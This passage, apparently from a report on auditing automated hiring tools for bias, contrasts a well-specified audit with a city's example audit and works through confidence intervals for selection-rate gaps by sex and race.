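| Property | Difference in selection rates between men and women | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and both |
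| Tolerance | 5 points in either direction | None |
| Error probability | 1%, with the test chosen in advance | None |
| Population | This employer's applicants for sales jobs | Applicants to several employers, for unnamed jobs |
| Access | Decisions by the committed model on cases the auditor drew | Past selections that the vendor supplied |
| Data freshness | Applications from July to December 2026, all later than the model | No dates |
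| Undecided cases | Insufficient information for applicants over 60, which is not a pass | No such verdict, but 250 people of unknown sex or race |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027, or any earlier change to the model | One year after the audit |

The city's example gives the property and an expiry date in full, the population and access in part, and very little of the rest. Real audits often contain less. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of them or, in 86%, the date the employer first used the tool. The expiry date is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the rule limits the age of the audit but not of its data. Some employers' 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as their 2023 audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which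 that auditor failed a tool.

The city's format is useful because it includes the counts, which let a reader choose a tolerance and do the missing test. With a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% error probability, the 90% interval for the gap between men and women in the example runs from −2.3 to 4.2 points, so the tool passes the test for sex. For White and Black applicants, the interval runs from 3.1 to 13.2 points, so the data are insufficient to show whether the tool passes. The pass for sex also depends on the 250 people the audit left out. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the gap would be 9.2 points.
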